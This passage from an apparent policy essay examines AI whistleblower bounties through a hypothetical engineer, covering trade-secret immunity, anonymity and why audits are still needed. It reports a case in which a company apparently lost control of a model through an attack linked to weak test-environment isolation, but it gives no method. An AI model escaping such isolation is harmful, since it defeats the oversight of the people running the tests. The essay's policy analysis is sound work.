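Nadia's employer already pays her to find security problems and report them to her manager. If the state offered $300,000 for reporting a flaw, she might keep it to herself until she could claim the bounty.

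Excluding safety staff altogether would be worse, because they are the people most likely to recognise a dangerous test. The law could make them eligible once they have recorded the problem in the normal way and the company has failed to act, hidden it or punished them. The SEC makes compliance staff wait 120 days, but an AI law could require only a few days, or no wait if the next dangerous test is due sooner.

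Finding the flaw is Nadia's job, so she would then earn nothing for it. The bounty would pay her for going beyond her job and revealing that her manager knew about the flaw and carried on.

### Trade secrets and hazardous information

A report about a test environment will almost certainly contain trade secrets, such as the design of the company's systems and the unreleased model's abilities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects Nadia under both federal and state trade secrets law if she discloses them in confidence, only to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, and solely to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include them in a court filing made under seal.

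The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so Nadia should say which law she thinks the company broke. It covers disclosures to federal, state or local officials, and a regulator in Brussels is not one. The Act does not excuse unlawful access, so she should not open files she has no permission to see. It also does not cancel a confidentiality contract, although SB 53 separately bars developers from using contracts to stop covered staff from making protected reports.

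An employee who takes too many documents can also be sued. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the insurer Unum against an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus would have to support with evidence. Nadia would be safer copying only what shows the problem, or telling the state which records to request.

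Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. A company that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed in a federal trade secrets case. This penalty is weak because the threat of an ordinary lawsuit is frightening enough to deter reporting.

SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report to the state from public records requests, but it does not clearly exempt a report from an engineer outside the safety team. The attorney general may share a covered employee's report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

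Some information is dangerous in itself. An engineer whose model gives useful advice on making a pathogen should not email that advice to anyone. She can describe the kind of output, explain how serious she thinks it is and identify where the company stores the logs, so that a specialist with the right clearance can examine them under controlled conditions. Nadia should likewise report that the isolation is weak and who knows about it, without writing instructions for getting past it. Classified information has separate rules, and sending some technical data on weapons abroad would be illegal.

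Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports about AI. They argue that companies would benefit too, because an office with trained staff is less likely to leak their secrets to competitors. Such an office would be an attractive target for hackers, so it should hold as little sensitive material as possible.

### Anonymity in a small industry

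People may work out that Nadia wrote the report even if her name is left off, since only a few people understand the test environment and she complained about it a week earlier. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit and quote former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared San Francisco's AI scene to a small college town with its own rumour mill. Even if the company never retaliates, a future employer might hear that she was probably the source.

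The state can help protect a whistleblower's identity by requesting records broadly. If it subpoenas the one email in which she warned her manager, the company will know who sent the tip. If it asks several developers for records of all their dangerous tests since January, she is much harder to identify. But a broad request takes longer and makes it easier for a company to send thousands of unhelpful pages. Her lawyer should therefore agree with the state in advance on how much risk of being identified she will accept for a faster result.

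Payment can also reveal the whistleblower's identity. If the state announced a $600,000 award for a tip about isolation, that would help her colleagues identify her. The SEC usually publishes awards without naming the company or the whistleblower, but it handles thousands of cases. An AI regulator may handle five, so leaving out names would protect her less. The regulator could announce several awards together once a year, without describing the cases.

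Published statistics could also expose whistleblowers. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about employee disclosures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If only three people report in a year, even combined information could help a company identify one of them. The state could withhold details until it had enough reports to hide each person among the others.

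### Why audits and mandatory reports are still necessary

Nadia's case depends on her having noticed the problem. According to the complaint against OpenAI, the company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If that is true, no employee could have reported the attack while it was happening, although someone could have reported the weak isolation or the irregular activity in May. A bounty can only draw out information that someone already has, while an audit can discover new information and a duty to monitor tests can force a company to collect it.

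SB 53 relies heavily on people like Nadia because it has no routine checks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's brief, points out that the state must depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) that protecting whistleblowers without regulating the technology is unfair to them, because it makes individuals the only obstacle to companies that have invested more than $100 billion in moving fast. A bounty would partly answer her objection by compensating some of those individuals, but public safety would still depend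 on the right person happening to see the danger and being willing to report it.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI says it could have started work on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent such losses of control. Both men supported the bill. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have examined this environment before July. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack. Illinois now requires audits, and some members of Congress have proposed them.

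Whistleblowers can help correct the weaknesses of audits. An auditor sees a sample of a company's work at certain times, and may hesitate to offend the client paying for the audit. METR and Redwood could investigate only what OpenAI allowed, and even a mandatory audit could miss a problem that managers were hiding. Someone like Nadia could tell the auditor which environment to inspect and which emails to request.

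*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a package of whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, public disclosure and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures also make a bounty easier to collect. If the law required an independent inspection before every dangerous test, Nadia would not have to persuade a court that the isolation was inadequate. She could report that nobody had inspected it, and the state could prove the violation by showing that the company had no inspection certificate.
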